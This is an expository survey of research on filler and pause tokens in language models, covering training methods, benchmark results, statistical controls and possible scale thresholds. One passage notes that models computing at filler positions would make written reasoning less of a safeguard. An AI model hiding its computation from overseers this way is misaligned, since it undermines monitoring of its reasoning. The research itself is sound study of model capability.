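Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) point out in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* that a written step supplies a target during training and serves as a scratchpad when the model is in use. Their method keeps the targets early in training, then removes the written steps a few at a time until the model answers immediately. This shortens the sequence, so the finished model has no filler positions.

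Huang and colleagues instead replace the removed steps with zeros, which keeps the positions available for computation. They first trained a four-layer network with all the steps visible, then replaced the eight results of the first level with zeros, followed by the four of the second and the two of the third. The error jumped after each removal but soon fell back to nearly zero. By the end, the network computed the parity correctly on every validation example with only padding between the input and the answer. Its attention maps showed that each layer computed one level, with each position attending to exactly the two values it combined. They also prove that this schedule works in general with log₂ k layers and a polynomial number of examples.

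The network was much simpler than a language model. Huang and colleagues fixed in advance which layer writes to which positions, restricted each position to reading from lower levels, and built in the function that combines two bits. The network only had to learn which two values to combine. The result supports the explanation of why filler is hard to learn and shows one way to teach it, but it gives no reason to expect that training on ordinary text would have the same effect.

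Larger models can also have this problem. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the use of filler in Qwen3-235B, which has about 7,000 times as many parameters as the small Llama. Fine-tuning on examples failed in every configuration they tested. They also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own filler and is rewarded only for a correct answer. On multiplication, the model soon settled on the NATO spelling alphabet, colors and fruits as filler, and it got better at the task. But it gained only about one percentage point over answering without filler, even when they counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was correct, and filler gave no advantage at test time. They did not isolate the cause, but a reward for the answer alone, like the word "True" at the end of a row of dots, contains no information about what the model should compute along the way.

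### When large models might learn it anyway

Pfau and colleagues expected large language models to develop the ability to use filler if two conditions hold. Natural language must contain problems that a model can split into parallel parts, and ordinary text must provide supervision for solving them in parallel.

The first condition requires a problem that has a parallel method and is too hard for the model to answer immediately. If the model can already answer immediately, the extra positions add nothing. Uplift on ordinary questions would be good evidence that such problems occur, and the results so far come close to this. Filler raised DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% on the small systems of equations that Brauer and colleagues devised. Baherwani and colleagues found gains in most of the 13 models they tested, on nested arithmetic, four-digit multiplication or both. But researchers designed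 these tasks to be short and easy to score, and it is still unknown how often people ask models questions of this kind.

The second condition concerns the training data. To count as parallel supervision, a text would have to state several partial results in a predictable order, each of which follows from the given information, and then a result that uses them all. An invoice is a plausible example, because the amount on each line is a price times a quantity, calculated independently of the other lines, and the total comes at the end. To show that such texts teach a model to use filler, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with these texts and one without, and find that filler helps only the first. Finding many such texts in a training corpus would not be enough.

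Neither Brauer and colleagues nor Baherwani and colleagues ran this experiment. They tested finished models whose original training data they did not control. Their results therefore contradict the broad claim that filler never helps without special training, but they don't establish that parallel text taught these models to use filler. Pfau and colleagues predicted only that the conditions would produce the ability, which could also have another origin.

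Next-token prediction itself might teach a model to use filler. Later positions read from earlier ones, so in training an error on a later token also changes how the network computes at the earlier positions. Pfau and colleagues cite studies in which the vector at one position helps to predict tokens several places ahead. A large model that has learned from ordinary text to prepare results in advance might do the same at a row of dots, without having seen any parallel demonstrations. If so, the sequential form of most written reasoning would be less of a safeguard than London and Kanade supposed.

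## Training models to use pause tokens

Pfau and colleagues got a small network to use its dots by mixing written solutions to the same puzzles into its training data. In 2023, Goyal and colleagues had already tried a more general method that needed no written solutions. They added a pause token to ordinary language-model training and relied on the model to learn how to use it through next-token prediction.

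### Pauses in pretraining and in fine-tuning

Developers usually train a language model in two rounds. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a large body of text, and fine-tuning adapts it to a particular task. Goyal and colleagues added pause tokens to one round, both, or neither, and compared the results.

Pretraining text has no marked answer to put a pause in front of, so the researchers inserted pauses at random positions, enough to fill 10% of each 2,048-token sequence. They skipped the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, wherever the next token was a pause. For example, if a pause follows "capital" in "Paris is the capital of France", the model is not trained to predict the pause, but at the pause it is trained to predict "of". It therefore learns to continue text after a pause but not to produce pauses. For fine-tuning, the researchers appended 10 or 50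 pauses to every question and computed the loss only on the answer.

The researchers trained models of 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each. Pauses counted towards this total, so the pause-trained models saw a tenth less real text. The table gives the larger model's scores with either 10 or 50 pauses, whichever did better. Models pretrained with pauses but finetuned without them also answered without them.

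| Task | No pauses | Only in fine-tuning | Only in pretraining | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Web Questions (facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
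| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

When pauses were used in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the model improved on eight of the nine tasks, but only SQuAD and CommonSenseQA showed large gains. The one-point rise on GSM8K was about as big as the variation between runs. Adding pauses only at fine-tuning had mixed effects, and scores fell on GSM8K and Web Questions. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that standard pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, and that a short round of fine-tuning does not undo this bias.

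The 130-million-parameter model improved on six tasks. It still gained up to 8 points on CommonSenseQA but did not improve on SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the model may be too small to carry out enough different computations to use the added positions, although one might expect a small model to benefit more from extra computation because it starts with less. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

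For a 100-token prompt, ten pauses take only about as much computation as two more layers on the 24-layer model. Goyal and colleagues argue that two extra layers would not normally produce a gain like the one on SQuAD.

### Extra positions or changed gradients

As a side effect of skipping the loss, the model in the Paris example no longer has to predict "of" at "capital", so training shapes the vector there differently. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, argue that pauses help largely through such changes to the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight.

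They fine-tune a model on written solutions with one pause at each boundary between reasoning steps, or between lines of code, and skip the loss wherever the next token is a pause. A mathematics solution gets about 16 pauses. The model still writes out its reasoning at test time, so the method doesn't put filler between a question and an answer. The results compare two differently trained models rather than measuring uplift within one model.

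In ordinary fine-tuning, the model has to predict the first word of the next step from the full stop that ends the current one. If a pause token follows the full stop, the model makes that prediction from the pause instead, and the full stop's vector can hold more of the information that later tokens use. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read a step's numerical result from the vector at its full stop. The probe was right 13.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 28.2% of the time after fine-tuning with masked pauses, which the model isn't trained to predict. When they trained the model to predict the pauses as well, the probe was right 27.0% of the time, so most of the improvement came from inserting the pauses rather than from masking them.

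They also propose that masked pauses reduce forgetting. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from one set of arithmetic rules, then another. It learned the second set equally well with or without pauses, but its error on the first set rose to about 6 nats (a unit of prediction error) without pauses and only about 1.5 with them. In a longer experiment with the same settings, the gap at this stage was smaller, with errors of 5.8 nats without pauses and 2.7 with them.

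Some of this may have a simpler explanation in the set-up. Only the second set of sequences contained pauses, in both training and testing, so the pauses could act as a label for which rules apply. Ordinary fine-tuning provides no such label, so the new rules interfere more with the old ones.

On real tasks, Kim and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on six Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Masked pauses raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.7 to 6.3 points. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gained the most, but more than half of its gain came from a set of 40 competition problems, on which it went from 4 correct answers to 11. Among the Qwen models, the gain in mathematics shrank slightly with size, from 2.5 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 1.7 points at 8 billion. On code, masked pauses added 0.4 to 2.5 points in the four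 models tested.

The placement of pauses made a considerable difference on Qwen3-1.7B, which suggests that the number of extra positions isn't all that matters. With the same number of pauses, the mathematics average was 53.9% when they were at step boundaries, 50.5% when appended to the question, 49.7% at random places and 46.4% just before hard-to-predict tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 51.4%. Training the model to predict the boundary pauses removed the gain. On the larger Qwen3-8B, however, appended pauses beat boundary pauses on five of six mathematics benchmarks.

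The evidence that better retention explains the gains is also weak. On Qwen3-1.7B, masked pauses raised accuracy on the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks from 67.1% to 68.9%. The model still solved 90.0% of the problems it had got right before fine-tuning, compared with 89.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, and it solved 41.1% of those it had got wrong, compared with 38.2%. By these figures, only about a quarter of the improvement came from retaining correct answers. On five tests of general ability, Qwen3-1.7B did better after mathematics training with masked pauses than without them, but the two larger Qwen models and the two smaller Llama models did slightly worse.

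In their reinforcement learning experiments, Kim and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of pauses on gradients from the effect of extra computation. The model wrote its practice solutions without pauses, and the researchers inserted pauses only when they calculated the weight updates, so any real benefit has to come from the altered updates. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.3 points over standard reinforcement learning for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 0.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter one. These gains are small, and on one benchmark the larger model dropped from 30.2% to 23.9%.

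These experiments make it plausible that pauses can help purely by changing how a model trains, but that doesn't explain the earlier SQuAD result. When Goyal and colleagues used pauses only in pretraining, the pauses changed the gradients throughout pretraining, yet the model scored only 38.4%. It scored 55.9% when it also had pauses during fine-tuning and at test time. Their pause-trained models also did much worse when they removed every pause at test time, although this may be partly because the input format was unfamiliar.

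### Fixed memory blocks

Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, insert eight "memory blocks" between the question and the answer. Each block consists of an opening token, two identical working tokens, and a closing token. These 32 tokens are the same for every question, so they fit the strict definition of filler.

Their training has two stages. The first uses written solutions and gives the model one block for each step. If a solution has three steps, the model has to write the second step after the first block, the third step after the second block, and the answer after the third. For a solution with T steps, the loss is

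L = −Σₜ λₜ log p(rₜ₊₁ | x, m₁, …, mₜ)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T, x is the question, m₁ to mₜ are the blocks so far, and rₜ₊₁ is the next written step, or the answer after the last block. The weights λₜ fall from 1 to 0 during this stage, with the earliest steps losing their weight first. An attention mask prevents the model from reading any other written step when it predicts one. Whatever it needs from the earlier steps must come from the question and the blocks. In the second stage, the researchers drop the written steps and train the model to give the final answer after each of the eight blocks.

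This gives each block its own target, which solves the problem the small network had with a row of dots in the 3SUM experiments. Aichberger and Hochreiter trained GPT-2 and two Llama models on about 386,000 school math questions and tested them on GSM8K.

| Model | Trained to answer immediately | Eight memory blocks | Written chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
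| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.2% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

The blocks also beat Coconut, a method in which the model feeds its own hidden vectors back in as inputs instead of writing words. Coconut scored 31.1%, 36.9% and 41.3%, even though feeding vectors back adds serial depth and fixed blocks don't. This advantage depends on how well Coconut is trained. Another group has reported 50.6% for Coconut on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, above the memory blocks' 43.1% under the same scoring convention. The blocks are still faster than a written chain. The 1-billion-parameter model began its answer after 16 milliseconds with blocks, and reached its answer after 420 milliseconds with a written chain.

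Some of the improvement may come from training on the written steps rather than from computation at the blocks. The models with blocks trained on those steps for six passes through the data, while the immediate-answer models never saw them. GPT-2 also had an additional round of ordinary training on written reasoning. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng and colleagues showed that a model can absorb written steps and then answer with no extra positions. A fair test would give a model comparable training on the steps and then have it answer without blocks.

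After the second stage, the 1-billion-parameter model scored about 43% across a wide range of block counts and lengths. This also raises doubts about whether the blocks divide up a large calculation, because removing some should then reduce accuracy. However, the model's answer often changed from one block to the next, more often from wrong to right than the reverse. At least one block produced the correct answer in 51.4% of cases, compared with 42.1% for the last block alone. Training also made the vectors at the blocks differ from question to question, which shows that they hold information about the problem but not that the answer depends on it.

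There is better evidence that the training signal matters. When Aichberger and Hochreiter skipped the first stage and trained only on final answers, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off well below the full method. Replacing written steps with blocks a few at a time also did much worse. With this approach, the model could predict a step from the remaining written steps, so it had little need to store anything in the blocks.

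### A pause in place of a paragraph

Chu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *SPOT*, supervise the vector at the pause directly. They start with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes long chains of thought. Each paragraph of its reasoning has a 30% chance of being replaced by a single pause. A frozen copy of the model reads the full text, and training pulls the vector at the pause towards the vectors the frozen copy computes across the missing paragraph.

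Before comparing the vectors, they pass each one through the model's frozen output layer and convert it into a weighted mixture of word vectors. This keeps the content of a pause readable as a list of likely words. For a pause with converted vector z and a paragraph with converted vectors h₁ to hₙ, the loss is essentially

(1/n) Σₜ ‖z − hₜ‖² = ‖z − h̄‖² + a constant

where h̄ is the average of the paragraph's vectors and the constant doesn't depend on z. The left side comes from optimal transport, a method for measuring how far apart two sets of points are. With only one point in one of the sets, it reduces to an average distance, and the right side shows that training pulls the pause towards the paragraph's mean.

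That makes one of Chu and colleagues' comparisons puzzling. They also trained a version that matches the pause to the paragraph's average, and it scored 15.7% on a 2025 mathematics competition, while the version trained with the transport loss scored 39.3%. If they took the average after the conversion, the two losses have the same gradient up to a scaling factor, so the difference in scores would have to come from that factor or some other detail of the training.

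A second training stage makes the model more reliable when pauses are inserted. The researchers insert pauses in various patterns, sample several solutions and train the model on the shortest correct one. At test time, they insert a pause after every third paragraph for mathematics problems and after every paragraph for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Across five benchmarks, the finished model was on average 2.3 points more accurate than the original and generated 37.5% fewer tokens. After the first stage alone, it generated 40.7% fewer tokens but was only 0.1 points more accurate, so the pauses may have replaced text without making the model better at solving problems. Nearly all the accuracy gain came with the second stage, which trained the model on selected correct solutions, and such training can help a model even without pauses. Showing that the pauses contributed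 would require a comparison with a model that went through the same selection without them.

In one example, two girls have collected 20 and 44 signatures and want 100. The model pauses instead of writing out the addition, then continues with 100 − 64 = 36. It may have computed the sum at the pause, but a 7-billion-parameter model could also have computed it when it wrote "64". Most of the reasoning stays visible. On the 2025 competition, the finished model still generated about 9,600 tokens per problem, down from about 11,400.

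Chu and colleagues' method also fails without its training signal, a loss that ties each pause to its paragraph. When they removed this loss, accuracy fell below the original model's, from 89.6% to 86.7% on GSM8K, from 36.0% to 24.0% on the 2025 competition and from 50.1% to 34.3% on GPQA-Diamond. Next-token prediction around the pauses did not make up for the missing text.

### The attempt on a 235-billion-parameter model

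Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, with a much weaker signal. Fine-tuning failed, and reinforcement learning mainly changed which filler the model chose. With filler, the share of problems it solved in at least one of eight attempts was one point higher than without filler, but its accuracy on a single attempt barely changed.

With filler, the model solved more problems when given eight attempts but did no better on a single attempt. This suggests that the filler made its answers more varied but not more reliable. A model that can choose among several word lists may reach different answers after different lists, and occasionally one of them is right. Computation that consistently produced a needed result should also raise accuracy on a single attempt.

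The reward depended only on the final answer, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a model of this size could learn to use filler better. Nobody has reported training a model this large on step-by-step targets at fixed positions, as Aichberger and Hochreiter did with far smaller models.

### Does training replace scale?

Memory blocks can partly make up for a model's smaller size on school mathematics. The 1-billion-parameter Llama with memory blocks scored 42.1%, higher than the 3-billion-parameter Llama trained to answer immediately, and GPT-2 with blocks came within three points of that larger model. The order was the same on GSM-Hard, a harder set of questions not used in training, although no model with blocks exceeded 12%.

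However, the benefit did not grow with size. The blocks gave GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama nearly three quarters of the improvement that a written chain would have given them, and gave the 3-billion-parameter Llama about 41%. The larger model gained much more from writing its steps down.

Some tasks seem to require a more detailed training signal than others. Goyal and colleagues used no written steps or special targets, yet their model learned to use pauses to find answers in a passage, a task where it can use the extra positions to process different parts of the text in parallel. The same training barely helped with school mathematics. Fixed tokens helped substantially there only when researchers specified during training what the model should compute at each one.

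Researchers have since found that large models gain from arbitrary dots or numbers that nobody trained them to use. None of these methods reproduces that result in small models, which learned to use particular tokens, in most cases for a narrow range of tasks. Training can therefore give a small model some of the same benefit, but there is no evidence yet that it gives the model the same general ability.

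## How to tell whether a model benefits without special training

Untrained uplift is the improvement a model gets from filler without being trained to use it. For closed models such as Claude and Gemini, "untrained" means only that the experimenter didn't train the model to use filler, since outsiders can't inspect the developer's training data.

A higher score with filler does not by itself show that the model computed anything at the extra positions. The model may have written out some reasoning, or the filler may have prompted it to answer more carefully. Small differences can also arise by chance.

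### From no benefit to large gains

In a 2023 test, Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, then replaced them with strings of "..." tokens. The strings ranged from zero tokens to the length of the longest chain, in steps of five. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and it fell slightly with longer strings on two of them, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

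However, most of these benchmarks left filler little room to help. Written reasoning raised the model's score from 28% to 43% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but it added less than five points on six of the others and lowered the score on the eighth. On the easier of two science benchmarks, the model already scored 96% without written reasoning. If a full chain of thought adds one point on a logic test, a row of dots is unlikely to help measurably. The result is therefore informative mainly about AQuA, where the steps of a solution often depend on one another. The prompt also contained no solved examples to show the model that an answer should follow the dots.

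GPT-4 was a partial exception among the models of 2023. In informal tests, it gained about ten percentage points on the school math benchmark GSM8K when it wrote out filler, such as the alphabet, before answering, and the gain reappeared with a second prompt. But GPT-4 did not improve on number sequences, and its results on addition and greatest common divisors were too noisy to show a trend. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit from filler.

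Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, then reported much broader gains in posts from 2025 and 2026. According to Brauer and colleagues, he found that filler helped several Gemini and Claude models answer questions that chain several facts together. On questions with three such steps, counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Baherwani and colleagues, who took their nested arithmetic task from his work, report that he also found gains from repeating the question.

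These results changed the prevailing view. But Greenblatt used newer models and different tasks than the 2023 tests did, so either change could explain why filler now helped.

### How the test works

Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication test is a good example of the method. They generated 1,000 four-digit problems to get the right difficulty. Most models can multiply three-digit numbers without written reasoning more than 90% of the time, which leaves little to gain, and five-digit multiplication is beyond even the strongest models they considered.

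The prompt begins with an instruction to reply with just the number. Ten solved examples follow, each with a question, a row of filler and the correct answer. The real question comes last, with the same row of filler and the word "Answer:" prefilled in the model's turn. For the baseline, the experimenters remove the filler from both the examples and the real question and change nothing else.

The filler has to come before "Answer:" in the prompt. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tried both orders on school and competition mathematics in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, and scores dropped sharply when the filler came last. A model that has just processed a long row of spaces tends to predict another space instead of an answer.

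Models that normally reason before they answer also need their reasoning switched off. Baherwani and colleagues did this through a setting in the service that ran the models. Brauer and colleagues prefilled an empty reasoning section for Kimi K2.5, so the model went straight to the answer.

When a question depends on a fact, a wrong answer may only mean that the model doesn't know the fact. For questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", Brauer and colleagues first asked for each fact alone and kept only those the model got right at least three times out of four. Errors on the remaining questions are then more likely to come from combining the fact with the other number.

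### The controls on Claude Opus 4.5

Baherwani and colleagues varied this set-up on Claude Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause" as filler.

| Condition | Multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Filler after the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| Filler after the question, not mentioned in the instructions | 80.8% | 51.7% |
| Filler before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |
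| Filler written by the model | 82.0% | 53.5% |

The most informative control is to put the filler before the question, where it hardly helps. If "pause" simply encouraged the model to be careful, or if any longer prompt helped, filler should work about as well there as after the question.

With 1,000 problems, the standard error of each multiplication score is about 1.4 points, and that of the difference between two scores is about 1.9. The 8.9-point gain from filler after the question is more than four times as large. The 1.6-point gain from filler before the question is well within the noise. (Baherwani and colleagues label their margins of error as 95% intervals, but the figures match single standard errors for 1,000 answers, so the intervals may really be about twice as wide.)

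Removing the mention of filler from the instructions made no difference, so the gain does not depend on telling the model to expect filler. The ten examples still contained filler, though, and may have had the same effect as the instruction.

The model scored highest when it wrote the filler itself, but the 1.3-point difference is too small to show that writing filler is better than receiving it. The result does show that the model can benefit without an experimenter supplying the filler.

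These controls do not fully establish the cause of the gain. Filler after the question also moves the answer further from the question and changes how the model distributes its attention, so Baherwani and colleagues do not attribute the gain to extra computation alone.

### Four tasks on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

Brauer and colleagues tested two large open-weight models. The table gives one example of each task, with accuracy before and after adding filler.

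| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The atomic number of silicon plus 62 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, so what is 2cad − 29? | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

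In the equations task, the model has to double 50 and subtract 21 to get 79, then double that and subtract 29 to get 129. The prompt also defines irrelevant variables, so the model must pick out the ones it needs. Kimi K2 received an easier version, with smaller constants and no multiplication by three, so the two models' scores on this task are not comparable.

DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the equations, where each step depends on the one before, but only three on the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, which are two separate lookups. This is not what one would expect if filler only let a model do independent steps in parallel. The equations' four steps fit easily into the model's 60 layers, so the dots did not have to add serial depth. They may have helped the model find the right variables or made each step more reliable.

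Longer filler helped more, up to a point. On one-fact questions, DeepSeek V3 reached about 72% accuracy with 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters, but the gain levelled off and then shrank with very long filler. Extra width should stop helping at some length, but very long rows of dots could also lower accuracy because they are unlike most of the text a model has learned from.

Scrambled versions of the count and the alphabet levelled off about ten points lower. They offer a similar number of positions, so that number can't be all that matters. Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler with any content works as long as the sequence is not disruptive. Perhaps an unpredictable sequence uses some of the computation that a predictable one leaves free.

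The gains also appeared in Kimi K2.5, which its developer had trained to reason in writing. Prefilled filler raised its score from 39% to 48% on two-fact questions and from 31% to 46% on the equations. When the model wrote its own filler for the equations, its score rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. Counting may have helped more simply because it takes more tokens than 25 dots.

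### Counting the answers that change

A gain of three points, such as DeepSeek V3's on two-fact questions, could be luck. Because the model answers the same problems in both conditions, an experimenter can check this with McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where the outcome changes. Let b be the number that go from wrong to right when the experimenter adds filler, and c the number that go from right to wrong. If filler makes no difference, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test computes

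χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

With a count as filler, 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 two-fact answers went from wrong to right, and Brauer and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.0005. That p-value implies that about 83 answers went from right to wrong, since (135 − 83)² / (135 + 83) is about 12.4. The net gain is then about 52 problems, or 3.5 percentage points. If filler had no effect, each of the 218 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. One would then expect 109 to improve, give or take about 7, so 135 would be very unusual.

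An unpaired test would compare roughly 21% with 24.6% as if they came from separate sets of problems. The gain would be only about 2.3 standard errors, compared with 3.5 in the paired test. Pairing removes the uncertainty about whether one set happened to be easier.

With filler, 135 answers improved and 83 got worse. Only the difference between these counts is evidence that filler helps, because a model that samples its answers will change some of them when it gets the same questions twice. About half of the changes that affect correctness will be improvements, even without filler.

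### When the model reasons anyway

McNemar's test requires both conditions to cover the same problems. This requirement isn't met when experimenters have to discard outputs in which the model wrote out its reasoning. Models tend to write out their reasoning on the harder problems, so the selection effect can be large.

Suppose a model gets 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones right when it answers immediately, and that filler has no effect. When the experimenter asks for filler, the model instead writes out its reasoning on 10% of the easy problems and 90% of the hard ones.

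| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Correct with an immediate answer | 400 | 100 | 500 (50%) |
| Outputs kept with filler | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Correct among those kept | 360 | 10 | 370 (74%) |

Accuracy appears to rise by 24 points even though the model has not improved on any problem. The experimenter could detect this by looking up the immediate answers to the same 500 problems, since about 74% of those answers would also be correct. That comparison would be fair, but it would show almost nothing about the hard problems.

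Something similar happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on nested arithmetic. When Baherwani and colleagues asked it to write a count before answering, it reasoned in 61% of its outputs and scored 67.4% on those without reasoning. When they prefilled the word "Answer:", it reasoned in less than 1% of its outputs and scored between 57% and 58.3%, depending on the configuration. The prefill removed about half of the apparent 21.6-point gain over the 45.8% baseline.

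Baherwani and colleagues could not use the same remedy for Claude Opus 4.6, because its provider does not allow prefilled text. The model's score on nested arithmetic appeared to rise from 61.7% to 91.7%, but it reasoned in about 90% of its outputs when asked to count. In another configuration, that share fell to 68%, so they had to discard fewer outputs, and the score was lower, at 80.8%.

Even the baseline for Opus 4.6 seems to have left out many problems, judging by the margins of error. If Opus 4.5's margin of 1.6 points corresponds to 1,000 answers, then Opus 4.6's margin of 2.4 points without filler corresponds to about 410 answers, and its margin of 3.1 points with filler to about 80. The 30-point gain would then compare two different sets of problems, one of them very small. On multiplication, Opus 4.6's margins correspond to about 1,000 answers both with and without filler, so its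 7.1-point gain there is more credible.

Discarding outputs that break the format can also hide a gain. When Kimi K2.5 broke the format for writing its own filler, it mostly left out the dots and answered immediately. If it did this on problems it found easy, the remaining problems were harder than average, and the true benefit was larger than the measured one.

### When a different filler reverses the result

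The choice of filler can determine whether an experiment finds a gain or a loss. Baherwani and colleagues tested all 17 of their filler types on Qwen3-235B. On multiplication, random numbers and digits of pi lowered the model's accuracy when it was given no solved examples, but with ten solved examples they raised it and were among the most helpful types.

Solved examples seem to make the result depend less on the kind of filler. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered accuracy when the prompt had no examples, but with two examples all 17 raised it, by an average of three points. With ten examples, all 17 still raised accuracy, and by similar amounts. This partly reconciles these results with those of Brauer and colleagues, who always gave five examples and found that dots, counts and the alphabet worked about equally well. But when the filler was 100 tokens long, five of the 17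 kinds lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy even with ten examples.

No single filler is best for every model or task. Counting as filler gave Claude Opus 4.5 its largest gains but did nothing for Qwen3-235B on multiplication with ten examples. Every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped it with nested arithmetic, where it got only about 11% right without filler. A test with one filler and one prompt can therefore miss a benefit that another combination would reveal.

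Trying many combinations raises the risk of a false positive. If 17 useless fillers each have a 5% chance of producing a significant difference, and the tests are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. Baherwani and colleagues therefore give more weight to effects that recur across settings than to any single comparison. Brauer and colleagues' result on equations is strong by this standard, because every filler length they tried produced a significant gain.

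Some drops in accuracy have nothing to do with calculation. For example, lists of animals used as filler made Qwen3.5-397B stop giving short answers. Mixing animals into a sequence of Fibonacci numbers had a similar effect, and once animals made up a quarter of the filler, the outputs became so long that the server timed out. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model multiplied badly or failed to give a short answer, so experimenters also need to report how many outputs had the right format.

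The way a model is hosted can also change its score. On the same multiplication problems, with no filler, Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% when Baherwani and colleagues ran it themselves and 99.3% through a commercial service. That difference is about as large as Claude Opus 4.5's gain from "pause". A baseline from one deployment therefore can't be used to judge filler on another.

### Do the gains extend to broad benchmarks?

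Brauer and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues measured uplift on short, artificial problems. Jang and colleagues looked for it on broader tests, including MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects, and the harder version of the science benchmark ARC. They tested models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters with six kinds of filler, such as spaces, periods and dashes. On these two benchmarks, they took the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the models could not write out any reasoning.

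The smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained the most, up to 12.4 points, and its accuracy kept rising until the filler reached 256 tokens. Qwen2.5-14B gained very little, and Qwen2.5-32B made small but steady gains. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in almost every case, roughly what guessing would achieve on four-option questions.

Jang and colleagues suggest that small models benefit most because they have the least capacity of their own. This would contradict the idea that only large models can use filler without training. But the prompts contained no solved examples, and without them any change in format may strongly affect a small model's answers. For instance, the model might pick one answer letter too often, and filler might reduce that bias without helping the model work out the answer.

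Placing filler before the question would help test this explanation, but Jang and colleagues compared only two positions, both after the question. Such an effect has been seen before in Qwen3-235B, which kept its gain on multiplication without solved examples even when the filler tokens could not attend to the question. The 12.4-point gain is also the best result from many combinations of filler and length, so it probably overstates the typical gain.

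Their mathematics results are harder to interpret because the models received written reasoning from the dataset, so the scores don't show how filler compares with answering immediately. Even so, Qwen2.5-14B gained almost nothing, and Llama 3.1 8B behaved inconsistently. As the filler grew longer, Llama's accuracy rose and then fell on GSM8K, but did the reverse on a set of 500 harder problems.

The evidence from broad benchmarks is thus mostly negative or ambiguous, but it comes from older or smaller models than those with the clearest gains. A better test would give models such as DeepSeek V3 or Claude Opus 4.5 ordinary questions that they often get wrong when answering immediately but usually get right with written reasoning. On questions without that gap, a null result would be weak evidence about whether the model can use filler.

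## Whether the benefit begins at a certain scale

Pfau and colleagues' 34-million-parameter network needed special training to use filler tokens, the commercial models of 2023 mostly gained nothing from them, and several large models of 2025 and 2026 benefit without any training. These results suggest that the benefit begins once models are big enough. Baherwani and colleagues describe Greenblatt's findings as suggesting an emergent ability, a term from Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They also apply the term to prompting methods that have no effect or do harm until the model is large enough. One of their examples is chain-of-thought prompting, which overtook direct answering only at about 100 billion parameters.

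Filler might follow the same course. But the models in this comparison differ in much more than size, and "scale" can mean several things.

### What the threshold could be a threshold in

The simplest candidate measure of scale is parameter count. Finding a threshold in parameter count would require a family of models that differ in size and little else, all tested on the same problems with the same filler. It would also require deciding whether to count all parameters or only those used for each token, because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network at a time. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion per token, while Kimi K2 has a trillion and uses about 32 billion, so which is larger depends on the measure.

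Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and it grows with both the model's size and the amount of training text. An experimenter could study it separately from size by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

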